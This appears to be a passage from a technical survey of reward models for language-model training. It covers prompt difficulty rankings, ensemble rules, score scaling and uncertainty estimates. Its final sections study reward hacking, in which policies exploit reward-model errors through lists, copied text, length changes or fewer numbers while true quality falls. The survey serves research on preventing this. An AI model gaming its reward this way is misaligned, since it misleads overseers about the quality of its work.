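To check that ten responses per prompt were enough, they compared the distribution of these averages with the distribution from twenty, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value was below 0.05, and they took this as support for using ten. But a low p-value is evidence that the two distributions differ. The difference could still be tiny, because with 61,000 prompts on each side, a gap of about 0.8 percentage points gives a p-value below 0.05. The test is also the wrong one for a ranking,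 since two distributions can match even if every prompt has changed rank.

A better check uses the share s of the variance in scores that lies between prompts. If two separate sets of N responses are averaged, the correlation between the two sets of averages should be about

s / (s + (1 − s)/N).

*Poolwise* (2026), a paper on using reward models to select responses across prompts, reports shares of 0.34 to 0.64 for six models on the HelpSteer2 validation data. With ten responses, those shares give correlations of 0.84 to 0.95, which is probably enough for a fairly stable ranking.

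### How far Skywork and ArmoRM agree

Xiao and colleagues then ranked the prompts with ArmoRM, which was trained on different data with a different loss. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was about 0.72, and more than 9,400 prompts were in the hardest quarter of both.

Each model's hardest quarter contains about 15,250 of the 61,000 prompts, and 62% of those prompts are also in the other model's hardest quarter. That overlap is about two and a half times the roughly 3,800 prompts expected if the rankings were unrelated.

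The overlap and the correlation are not separate evidence of agreement. If the two models' averages follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.72 implies an overlap of about 9,600 prompts, close to the reported figure. The same correlation implies that the models agree on which of two prompts is harder about 76% of the time and put a prompt in the same quarter of the ranking about half the time.

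In another check, Xiao and colleagues took 200 prompts from each quarter of a difficulty ranking and asked GPT-4o to rate their difficulty from 1 to 10. They grouped the ratings into four equal bins, which matched the quarters in more than 85% of cases. This seems surprising, because GPT-4o would then match the ranking much more closely than a second reward model does.

Changing the policy affected the prompt ranking about as much as changing the reward model. When two different policies wrote the responses, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was about 0.68, and more than 9,000 prompts were in the hardest quarter of both.

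Comparing ranks makes sense here because the two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, use very different scales. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, measured the score gap between the better and worse response in RewardBench pairs. Across categories, the average gap ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 for Skywork and from 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM.

### The same order of prompts with opposite orders of responses

Two reward models can rank prompts identically and still disagree about every pair of responses. Take any reward model r and define a reversed version:

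r′(x, y) = 2D(x) − r(x, y).

Its average for each prompt is 2D(x) − D(x) = D(x), so the difficulty ranking is unchanged. But for any two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = −[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)],

so the order of the responses is reversed. The opposite case is just as easy to build. Adding 10 − 2D(x) to every score under a prompt keeps the order of its responses but changes its average to 10 − D(x), which reverses the order of the prompts. The table shows both versions for three prompts with three responses each, with the averages in parentheses.

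| Prompt | Original scores | Reversed responses | Reversed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 (2) | 3, 2, 1 (2) | 7, 8, 9 (8) |
| 2 | 4, 6, 5 (5) | 6, 4, 5 (5) | 4, 6, 5 (5) |
| 3 | 9, 7, 8 (8) | 7, 9, 8 (8) | 3, 1, 2 (2) |

A developer using the model with reversed responses would choose the same easy prompts as with the original, but the chosen and rejected responses in every DPO pair would be swapped. The model with reversed prompts would produce the same pairs as the original but rank the easiest prompt as the hardest.

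Pooling all nine scores would hide how the models rank responses to the same prompt. The ordinary correlation between the original scores and the reversed-response scores is 0.8, even though the two models rank every pair of responses to the same prompt in opposite orders. In general, this correlation is 2s − 1, where s is again the share of variance between prompts, so it is high here because s is 0.9. The reversed-prompt scores have a correlation of −0.8 with the original scores, even though both rank every set of responses the same way.

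*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists RewardBench accuracies of 93.1% for Skywork and 90.4% for ArmoRM, so the two models must rank at least 83.5% of those pairs the same way. On the harder JudgeBench, they score 62.9% and 59.7%, so they could agree on anywhere from about 23% to 97% of pairs. Newer reward models of the same size do much better, with one scoring 80.0% on JudgeBench.

There is weak evidence that the two models reward different things in a response. In Nadaf's tests, which used only two pairs of responses each, Skywork gave lower scores to confident wording and heavier formatting, while ArmoRM gave higher scores to both. If both models scored the same ten responses to each prompt, Xiao and colleagues had the data for a much better comparison, but they report only the agreement on prompts.

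### Why the average scores agree at all

Skywork's and ArmoRM's average scores for each prompt have a correlation of 0.72. This needs an explanation because Skywork was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to every score for a prompt. Its training therefore did not directly determine its average score for any prompt, and in principle those averages could have been unrelated to ArmoRM's.

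Part of the explanation is probably that a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns from preference pairs that refusals are worse than answers, it will tend to give refusals low scores on every prompt, so a prompt that the policy always refuses will have a low average score. The loss doesn't require this, but it is a natural result of learning general features of good and bad responses.

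ArmoRM's averages have a more direct source. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict 19 kinds of absolute rating, such as helpfulness and correctness, which can differ from one prompt to another. But they froze a Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted only a new final layer to the ratings, so ArmoRM is not a pure regression model.

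ArmoRM also weights the ratings differently for each prompt, so its difficulty ranking depends partly on those weights. For example, if the responses to a prompt average 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, the prompt's average score will be 0.9 with all the weight on safety and 0.5 with all the weight on helpfulness.

The two models also come from the same family. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork is built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ArmoRM on Llama 3 8B. ArmoRM's training data included about 240,000 examples from UltraFeedback, the source of the test prompts. Testing reward models from other families on prompts that none of them had trained on would better show how general the agreement is.

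Reward models may also agree on differences between prompts that human ratings do not show. On HelpSteer2, 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores lay between prompts, but *Poolwise* estimates the share for human ratings at −1%, effectively zero. Human ratings did differ between prompts in the older HelpSteer data, where the share was 26%, compared with 45% to 65% for eighteen released models. On that data, *Poolwise* also finds that the prompt-level information in the raw scores is useful for selecting helpful responses.

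### Hard prompts or bad prompts?

A prompt can get a low average reward for reasons other than difficulty. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (*R.I.P*, 2025) treat low reward as a sign of a poor prompt. They sampled 64 responses to each of 20,000 real user prompts, scored them with ArmoRM, and removed prompts whose worst response scored low. This cut the share of prompts that language models judged low-quality from 22.9% to 10.4%, and the share of potentially unsafe prompts from 12.27% to 0.04%. Many of the removed prompts were unclear or nonsensical, and unsafe requests tended to get short responses with low scores.

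Other evidence suggests that responses to harder prompts can get higher rewards. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label the difficulty and quality of prompts in five preference datasets, including UltraFeedback. It scored the existing responses with FsfairX, the Bradley-Terry reward model that ArmoRM was built from. Average rewards tended to rise with difficulty, for both chosen and rejected responses, and also rose with prompt quality.

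This does not directly contradict Xiao and colleagues, who used responses from a single small policy, which may do worse on hard prompts. The UltraFeedback responses came from 17 language models, including GPT-4. The difficulty analysis by Djuhera and colleagues also left out pairs that FsfairX ranked differently from the dataset's label. Still, the two results show that average reward is not a reliable measure of difficulty in general, because it depends on which models wrote the responses and how clear the prompt is.

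*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses "difficulty" in another sense, calling a preference pair hard when the implicit rewards of its two responses are close. It recommends keeping the hard pairs because they give a stronger training signal. This can be combined with keeping easy prompts, since a prompt can have a high average reward and two responses with nearly equal scores.

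### Training on the easiest prompts

Xiao and colleagues tested whether their difficulty ranking was useful for DPO training. They trained one policy on the hardest quarter of the prompts and three others on random samples of the same size from the remaining prompts. The table gives their length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Starting policy | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, range of three runs |
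|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.10 | 24.23 | 28.15–30.83 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.63 | 25.96 | 28.32–28.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.75 | 34.31 | 34.45–35.25 |

Training on the hardest prompts still improved every policy, but Tulu and Mistral gained more from the easier ones. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the strongest of the three before training, the average difference was less than half a point, smaller than the spread among its three runs.

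In the next test, Xiao and colleagues kept only the easiest 30% of prompts. They ran it on Tulu with Skywork, with ArmoRM, and with a third reward model, released with RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | All prompts | Random 30% | Easiest 30% | Gain over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 34.37 | 33.48 | 38.89 | 4.52 |
| ArmoRM | 36.39 | 35.12 | 39.45 | 3.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 37.59 | 35.03 | 40.09 | 2.50 |

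In each case, training on the easiest 30% of prompts beat training on all of them. The random samples did slightly worse than the full set, so the gain did not come just from using fewer prompts.

The size of the gain with Skywork is less certain, because Xiao and colleagues chose the 30% figure using AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark they also used to report the result. For Tulu, they tried shares from 10% to 50%, and 30% did best. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the gain. The three Tulu runs on easier prompts had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If five shares were equally good and their results varied by that much, the best result would be about 1.6 points too high on average. This rough estimate suggests that tuning alone does not explain a gain of 4.5 points.

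The gains were smaller on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that they did not use to choose the share. With Skywork, the win rate there rose from 38.8% to 40.1% for Tulu and from 21.2% to 23.1% for Mistral. The tests with the other two reward models used the 30% share chosen with Skywork, but on the same policy and benchmark, so their results are not fully independent confirmation.

The three reward models may also have selected many of the same prompts. Under the joint normal assumption, about two-thirds of the prompts in Skywork's easiest 30% would also be in ArmoRM's. Training on prompts selected by one of these two models, with pairs labeled by the other, would show whether a difficulty ranking remains useful when the reward model changes.

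Xiao and colleagues tried to get better responses to the hardest prompts by choosing the best of 20 instead of 5, and by taking the chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. None of these runs clearly beat ordinary training on all the prompts, and one fell to 26.08%. Training on easy prompts first and hard ones later did not help either. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the policy's own capacity limits what it can learn from hard prompts. But if some low-scoring prompts are unclear, better responses to them might not help even a more capable policy.

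The hard prompts held back Tulu but not Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both have 8 billion parameters and come from the same pretrained model, so the difference must come from their later training, not their size.

Filtering can also help stronger policies when the prompts are less carefully selected. Yu and colleagues trained the same Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on prompts from real users, and filtering raised its win rate from 48.4% to 57.8%. It raised the win rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 54.3% to 67.7%. Their filter also selected for longer rejected responses and smaller reward gaps, so the gains don't come from the reward level alone. UltraFeedback's prompts are mostly clear and well written, which may be why removing the low-scoring ones made little difference to the stronger policy in the earlier test.

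## How are several reward models combined into one reward?

A developer with several reward models that rank responses differently can use them all in an ensemble. Each model scores every response, and a rule combines the scores into a single reward. The rules differ in how they treat disagreement between the models, and most of them work badly if the models score on different scales.

### Five rules and one faulty member

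Call the models in the ensemble its members. If K members give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, their mean and variance are

μ = (r₁ + … + r_K)/K and σ² = [(r₁ − μ)² + … + (r_K − μ)²]/K.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the first four rules in the table. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the mean, the minimum and the last rule, in which λ sets the size of the penalty.

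| Rule | Reward | Errors it handles well |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | Independent errors that are as often too high as too low |
| Median | middle score | Large errors by fewer than half of the members |
| Minimum | lowest score | Overestimates, if at least one member avoids them |
| Mean minus standard deviation | μ − σ | Errors on which the members disagree |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | μ − λσ² | The same, with most of the penalty on large disagreements |

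Averaging the rewards from several models reduces only the part of the error that the models don't share. If each of K models has error variance v and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the average has error variance v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]. With five models, this is 0.2v if the errors are independent and 0.6v if their correlation is 0.5.

Suppose five members score three responses to one prompt. Members 1 to 4 are roughly right, but member 5 scores the bad response far too high and the excellent one far too low.

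| Response | Members 1–4 | Member 5 | Mean | Median | Minimum | μ − σ | μ − 0.5σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 4, 4, 5, 5 | −3 | 3.0 | 4 | −3 | −0.03 | −1.60 |
| Good | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 | 1.37 | 1.80 |
| Bad | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 12 | 2.4 | 0 | −1 | −2.44 | −9.32 |

Only the mean ranks the bad response above the good one. Member 5 scored the excellent response too low, so three of the other four rules rank it below the good one, and one of these, the minimum, ranks it last. The median ranks all three responses correctly, but it would fail if three members made the same mistake.

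A small overestimate by one ensemble member lowers the reward under the standard-deviation penalty but can raise it under the variance penalty. If four members agree and the fifth is too high by d, the mean rises by d/5 and the standard deviation by 2d/5, so μ − σ falls by d/5, however small d is. With the variance penalty and λ = 0.5, the reward changes by d/5 − 0.08d², which is positive for any d below 2.5, so a policy could still gain a little from the error.

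The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles μ and σ but quadruples σ², so a value of λ that suits one ensemble may be wrong for another.

No rule helps when all the members make the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which every member gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. In their best-of-64 test on Reddit summaries, the rules performed similarly. With the largest models and different pretraining seeds, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above the starting policy's summary 90.0% of the time with the mean and 88.3% with the minimum. With the smallest models, the minimum and μ − σ did slightly better than the mean.

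### Why raw scores don't mix

The members in that example used the same scale, but reward models trained with different losses usually don't. The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores determines the probability that one response is preferred to the other, while the gap between two regression scores is a difference in predicted ratings. Even models trained with the same loss can differ in scale. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that their reward models had different scales, and they considered it meaningless to compare the scores directly.

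Suppose model P gives scores from −5 to 36 and model Q gives scores from 0 to 1. P gives response A 20 and response B 18, a difference of 5% of its range. Q gives A 0.05 and B 0.95, a difference of 90% of its range. Averaging the raw scores gives 10.03 for A and 9.48 for B, so A ranks higher even though Q scores B much higher. Q's scores can differ by at most one point, so Q can't reverse P's ranking when P's scores differ by more than one point, or 2.4% of P's range.

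Q dominates instead when the reward is the minimum score. Whenever P's score is above 1, Q's score is lower and becomes the reward, so P's score doesn't affect it.

The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores doesn't affect how the mean ranks responses to one prompt, because it shifts all their averages equally, but it does affect the other rules. Suppose two members score one response 3 and 2 and another response 2 and 3. The responses tie under all five rules. If the second member adds 10 to every score for this prompt, the scores become 3 and 12 for the first response and 2 and 13 for the second. The means still tie at 7.5, but the standard deviations are now 4.5 and 5.5. Both penalties and the minimum now favor the first response, although neither member has changed its ranking.

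### Putting scores on a common scale

Developers who train the members themselves can use the squared-sum penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues to remove most of the arbitrary constant. With it, the loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where σ( ) is the logistic function and η is 0.01. (Their printed formula has a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, but the text describes a penalty.) If the two rewards have midpoint m, their sum is 2m and the penalty is 4ηm², so it puts no direct pressure on the gap between them. It therefore leaves differences in scale, and it can't help with a released model unless the developer trains that model further.

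Standardizing scores within a prompt corrects both problems and works with any model. This means subtracting a member's average score over the responses to that prompt from each of its scores, then dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. Standardizing over a whole dataset is simpler but leaves the differences between prompts in place.

Averaging ranks also works with any model. Each member ranks the responses, and the response with the lowest average rank wins. The table adds a third response, C, to the example with P and Q.

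| Response | P | Q | Average score | P, standardized | Q, standardized | Average standardized score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.05 | 10.03 | 0.93 | −1.22 | −0.15 | 2.0 |
| B | 18 | 0.95 | 9.48 | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| C | 10 | 0.50 | 5.25 | −1.39 | 0.00 | −0.69 | 2.5 |

B now scores better under both methods, which also limit the damage one faulty member can do. Among n responses, a standardized score can't exceed √(n − 1), however extreme the raw score. For five responses, that limit is 2. In the example with the faulty fifth member, averaging ranks gives the right order, with 1.4 for the excellent response, 2.0 for the good one and 2.6 for the bad one.

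Both methods also have drawbacks. They need several responses to the same prompt, which best-of-n and DPO already provide but some reinforcement-learning setups don't. The result can also depend on which other responses are in the set. For example, without C, A and B would tie under both methods. Ranking discards the size of the gaps between scores. Standardizing stretches small gaps when all the responses are about equally good, which can make noise look like a strong preference.

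### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble of M reward models needs M times the memory and computation of a single model. Coste and colleagues found that four members usually did about as well as five, but running even four large models throughout policy training takes a lot of memory and computation. Developers can reduce both by having the members share most of the network.

| Design | What developers train | What they run for each response | Keeps separate scores? |
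|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | M complete models | M complete models | Yes |
| Several heads | M small heads | One shared body and M heads | Yes |
| Low-rank adapters | M adapters | The shared body M times, once with each adapter | Yes |
| Weight averaging | M complete models | One model | No |

In a multi-head ensemble, the body of the language model turns a response into an internal state, and several small networks, called heads, each turn that state into a score. If the state has 4,096 numbers, a head with two layers of 128 units has about 0.54 million parameters. Twenty such heads add about 11 million, very little for a model with billions. But all the heads use the same state, so if the body doesn't represent the difference between a correct proof and a plausible wrong one, none of the heads can detect it.

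*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* also uses a shared body, training a Bradley-Terry head and several regression heads on it together. The regression task made the Bradley-Terry head more resistant to reward hacking on unfamiliar responses, and the Bradley-Terry task improved the regression heads' scores enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. These benefits don't require the heads to score on a common scale, because they come through the shared body.

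**Low-rank adapters.** A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product BA of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 parameters, 0.8% of the number in W. The five adapters that Zhai and colleagues trained on Llama 2 7B had 1.25% as many parameters as the model. On the smaller OPT-350M, the share was 4.53%. Adapters save memory, but because each one changes the calculations inside the body, scoring a response with five adapters takes nearly as much computation as with five full models.

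Plain adapters were too similar for their disagreement to be a good sign of error. Zhai and colleagues therefore stacked the adapters' A matrices into one matrix and trained them to give it a high ratio of nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If each A matrix has r perpendicular rows, all of the same length, five identical adapters give a ratio of √r. Five adapters whose rows are also perpendicular to one another's give √(5r), about 2.2 times as much. Calculating the singular values slows training.

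A single fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B correctly ranked 68.5% of pairs in human preference data on helpfulness, compared with 71.0% for five plain adapters and 72.0% for five diverse adapters. With OPT-350M on summaries, the figures were 69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of combining models, because they include neither a single adapter nor five fully fine-tuned models.

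The paper's calibration results are harder to interpret. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Zhai and colleagues report values between 0.48 and 0.52. A model with 70% accuracy would have an error of only 0.2 if it assigned 50% confidence to every prediction, and 0.3 if it assigned 100%. The high values could arise because the paper groups pairs by how much higher the chosen response scores than the rejected one, which would put correct and wrong predictions in separate groups.

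**Weight averaging.** Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train M reward models from the same pretrained model and average their weights φ₁ to φ_M:

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M.

The result is one reward model that costs no more to run than any of the originals. Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually ruins them, but it can work when they started from the same pretraining. Ramé and colleagues found that for any t between 0 and 1,

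accuracy of (1 − t)φ₁ + tφ₂ ≥ (1 − t) × accuracy of φ₁ + t × accuracy of φ₂.

The models still need to differ, or averaging would add nothing, so each training run uses a different data order and slightly different settings. The runs can also start from different checkpoints from the same supervised fine-tuning run. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward-training run took less compute but worked less well.

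Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights also handles wrong labels better than averaging scores. Different runs memorize wrong labels differently but share useful features, so averaging their weights preserves mostly those features. In their summarization experiment, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

WARM has two limits as a substitute for an ensemble. It produces only one score, so a developer can't measure disagreement between models or apply the median, the minimum or either penalty. It also can't combine models with different pretraining, though this variety made the T5 ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues most effective.

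### Deriving the rules from one formula

Coste and colleagues chose their rules by intuition and experiment. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the same three rules from one formula. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. In an ensemble of K models, each model's score has probability 1/K.

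They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favorable distribution Q but pays a cost for moving away from p. The reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

reward = minimum over Q of { average of r under Q + β KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The best choice for the adversary is to multiply the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which gives low rewards more weight. Putting that choice back into the formula gives

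reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p. When β is very large, changing p costs too much and the reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the reward is the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

The next table applies the formula to the three responses from the first example.

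| Response | Mean | Exact, β = 10 | Variance penalty, β = 10 | Exact, β = 1 | Variance penalty, β = 1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 3.0 | 2.48 | 2.54 | −1.39 | −1.60 | −3 |
| Good | 2.0 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1 |
| Bad | 2.4 | 1.48 | 1.23 | −0.02 | −9.32 | −1 |

Both versions rank all three responses correctly at β = 10, but they differ greatly on the bad response at β = 1. Member 5's score of 12 has little effect on the exact formula, but it increases the variance penalty, which lowers the reward far below −1, the lowest score any member gave. Hahami and colleagues show the same effect with ten members and point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a low reward.

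The paper suggests using the same β as in the policy's KL penalty, so that developers wouldn't need to tune λ. That seems much too pessimistic for common settings. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in reinforcement learning, which would make λ equal to 50, but they reported results with a λ of 0.1. At β = 0.01, the exact formula with five members is at most β log 5, or 0.016, above the minimum. Hahami and colleagues also allow separate values of β, but developers would then have to tune the penalty.

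A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error is √(2/4), or about 71%, of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default, because five scores give even less information about the rest of the distribution's shape. With λ at 50, though, errors in the variance could easily outweigh real differences in quality.

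The derivation doesn't prove that uncertainty should lower a reward. The same paper also derives β log E[exp(r/β)] from a Bayesian starting point without an adversary, and this value is never below the mean. At β = 1, it would give the bad response a reward of 10.4. The reason for a penalty is the expectation that training will move the policy toward responses whose reward the model overestimates.

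### Which method estimates uncertainty best?

A penalty for disagreement works only if the members disagree more where they are more often wrong. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, test this for four methods, each of which gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u:

- 20 small heads on a frozen language model
- 8 low-rank adapters of rank 16
- 20 random dropout masks, which switch off different parts of a DPO-trained policy's final internal state before it calculates the implicit reward
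- one Bayesian linear head, which estimates uncertainty from the training data without an ensemble

For the first three, u is the standard deviation of the individual rewards. For the Bayesian head, it is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the internal state for the response and

H = Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + cI.

The sum runs over the training pairs, I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. Uncertainty is lower in directions where more training pairs differed. Suppose c is 0.01 and 100 pairs each differ by 1, all in the same direction. A state of length 1 in that direction has an uncertainty of about 0.1, while a state of length 1 in a direction where no pairs differed has an uncertainty of 10. Calculating the uncertainty takes only one pass through the language model and one extra matrix calculation.

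The methods turn r and u into an interval from r − bu to r + bu, with b fixed for each method. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

score = T/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − F/((1 − a) + 0.2a),

where a is accuracy, T is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and F is the share on which it is confident and wrong. If a model is right on 80% of pairs, with T at 50% and F at 5%, its score is 0.595 − 0.139, or about 0.46.

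Yang and colleagues trained the methods on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested them on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods needed more compute, so they were tested only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

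The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the 20 small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. With a general Qwen model, the two frozen-body methods did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the body. The frozen-body methods improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

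Calibration was similar across the methods. The expected calibration error was generally below 0.10. The corresponding error for the interval bounds was generally below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

*RewardUQ* also trains its small heads and adapters with the squared-sum penalty, because arbitrary constants would otherwise inflate the standard deviation and look like uncertainty. The Bayesian head has a related problem because its matrix H contains only differences between responses to the same prompt, which cancel whatever the two internal states have in common. The formula therefore gives that shared part high uncertainty, so the reported uncertainty can be high for both responses even when their order is clear.

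A developer who already has a good reward model can add a Bayesian head or several small heads with little extra compute. These heads estimate uncertainty only in the final layer, so errors in the body of the model affect their rewards without raising the estimated uncertainty. Yang and colleagues tested only fixed benchmark pairs and trained no policies, so their scores don't show which method would work best when a policy is learning to exploit the reward.

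## Do ensembles prevent reward hacking?

Ensembles make reward hacking less common and less severe, but they don't reliably prevent it, because a policy can still exploit errors that all the members share. Two studies from 2023 came to different conclusions about how much this matters.

### An experiment with simulated labels

To detect reward hacking, researchers need a measure of true quality that they can apply throughout training. Coste and colleagues used a design introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. They labeled pairs of responses with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models, of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy of 1.4 billion parameters to maximize the smaller models' reward. If that reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, the policy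 is hacking.

Human annotators often disagree, so the team ran the experiment both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels reversed at random. The five reward models in each ensemble had the same base model, data and training settings, and differed only in their random seed.

The best-of-n tests used n up to 12,500, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used either of the two conservative rules, the minimum or the variance penalty.

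Reward hacking was harder to prevent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The conservative rules reduced it but did not stop it on their own. Combining them with a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which limited how much the policy improved. The conservative rules still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy, so an ensemble has benefits beyond those of a larger reward model.

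### An experiment with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used human-labeled preference pairs and built ensembles of five T5 reward models. In one kind of ensemble, the models had different pretraining seeds. In the other, they differed only in fine-tuning seed, as in the earlier experiment. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the best of 64 TL;DR summaries above one from the starting policy. The reward models being evaluated had 3 billion parameters, and the ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

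| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ensemble across pretraining seeds | 90.0% |
| Ensemble across fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |

The pretraining ensemble had about a third fewer losses than the single model, and the fine-tuning ensemble about a seventh fewer. But the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have made some of the same errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on that data, to compare responses. It also favored ensembles over single models. On summaries, it favored the pretraining ensemble over the fine-tuning one, but on the Helpfulness conversations the two did not differ significantly.

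Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, and some policies clearly hacked the reward, improving on their training objective while their scores from the larger T5 judge fell. This happened most with single reward models, but also in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, it happened only when the members had 220 million parameters. PaLM 2's judgments showed more hacking than the T5 judge's scores did, which suggests that the T5 judge shared some of the reward models' errors.

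### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Ensembles beat single reward models in both, and neither study found that an ensemble alone always prevents hacking in reinforcement learning. They still disagree about how well ensembles work with a KL penalty. Coste and colleagues found that an ensemble with a small penalty was enough to prevent hacking, while Eisenstein and colleagues used a KL penalty in every run and still saw hacking with some ensembles.

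The type of label error may explain part of this. Randomly reversed labels don't consistently favor any kind of response, so models with different seeds can fit them in different ways, and averaging removes some of the resulting error. But human errors can follow a pattern that every model learns. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier project that collected 60,000 human comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its developers thought annotators under time pressure had preferred copied text because they could quickly see it was accurate. Five reward models trained on those labels would probably all have favored copying.

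The results also depend on how true quality is measured. In the simulated experiment, the gold model both provided the labels and scored the results, so any answer it scored highly counted as good. If it had scored long answers too highly, a policy that learned to write long answers would have appeared to improve. The experiment can therefore show whether an ensemble recovers the gold model's preferences, but not whether those preferences are correct.

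Eisenstein and colleagues also point to a difference in training. They trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the KL divergence and the reward during a run. A policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at that KL divergence, so its result can understate how much hacking is possible.

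### Failures that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the policies' writing that the ensembles failed to prevent. On Helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists by the end of training. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its five members when each was used alone. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and the share was about the same for chosen and rejected responses, so the labels did not obviously favor lists. The reward models may have learned to reward other features that lists tend to have.

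On TL;DR, training with the ensemble doubled the length of summaries and of the longest character sequence they shared with the original post. This greatly amplified weak preferences in the data, where chosen summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and people only slightly preferred copying.

A third task rewarded news summaries for being factually consistent with the article. The policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for error. Every member of the ensemble rewarded this strategy, and ensembles improved little on single models.

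Even conservative rules can miss such failures. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence, although extra sentences don't improve quality. With each sentence, the mean reward rises by 1 point and the minimum by 0.8. The standard deviation of the five scores rises by 0.14, so the mean minus the standard deviation still rises by 0.86. Under all three rules, the policy can increase its reward without limit by adding sentences. The variance penalty would eventually stop this because it grows with the square of the number of extra sentences, but with λ = 0.5 the reward would keep rising until the policy had added 50.

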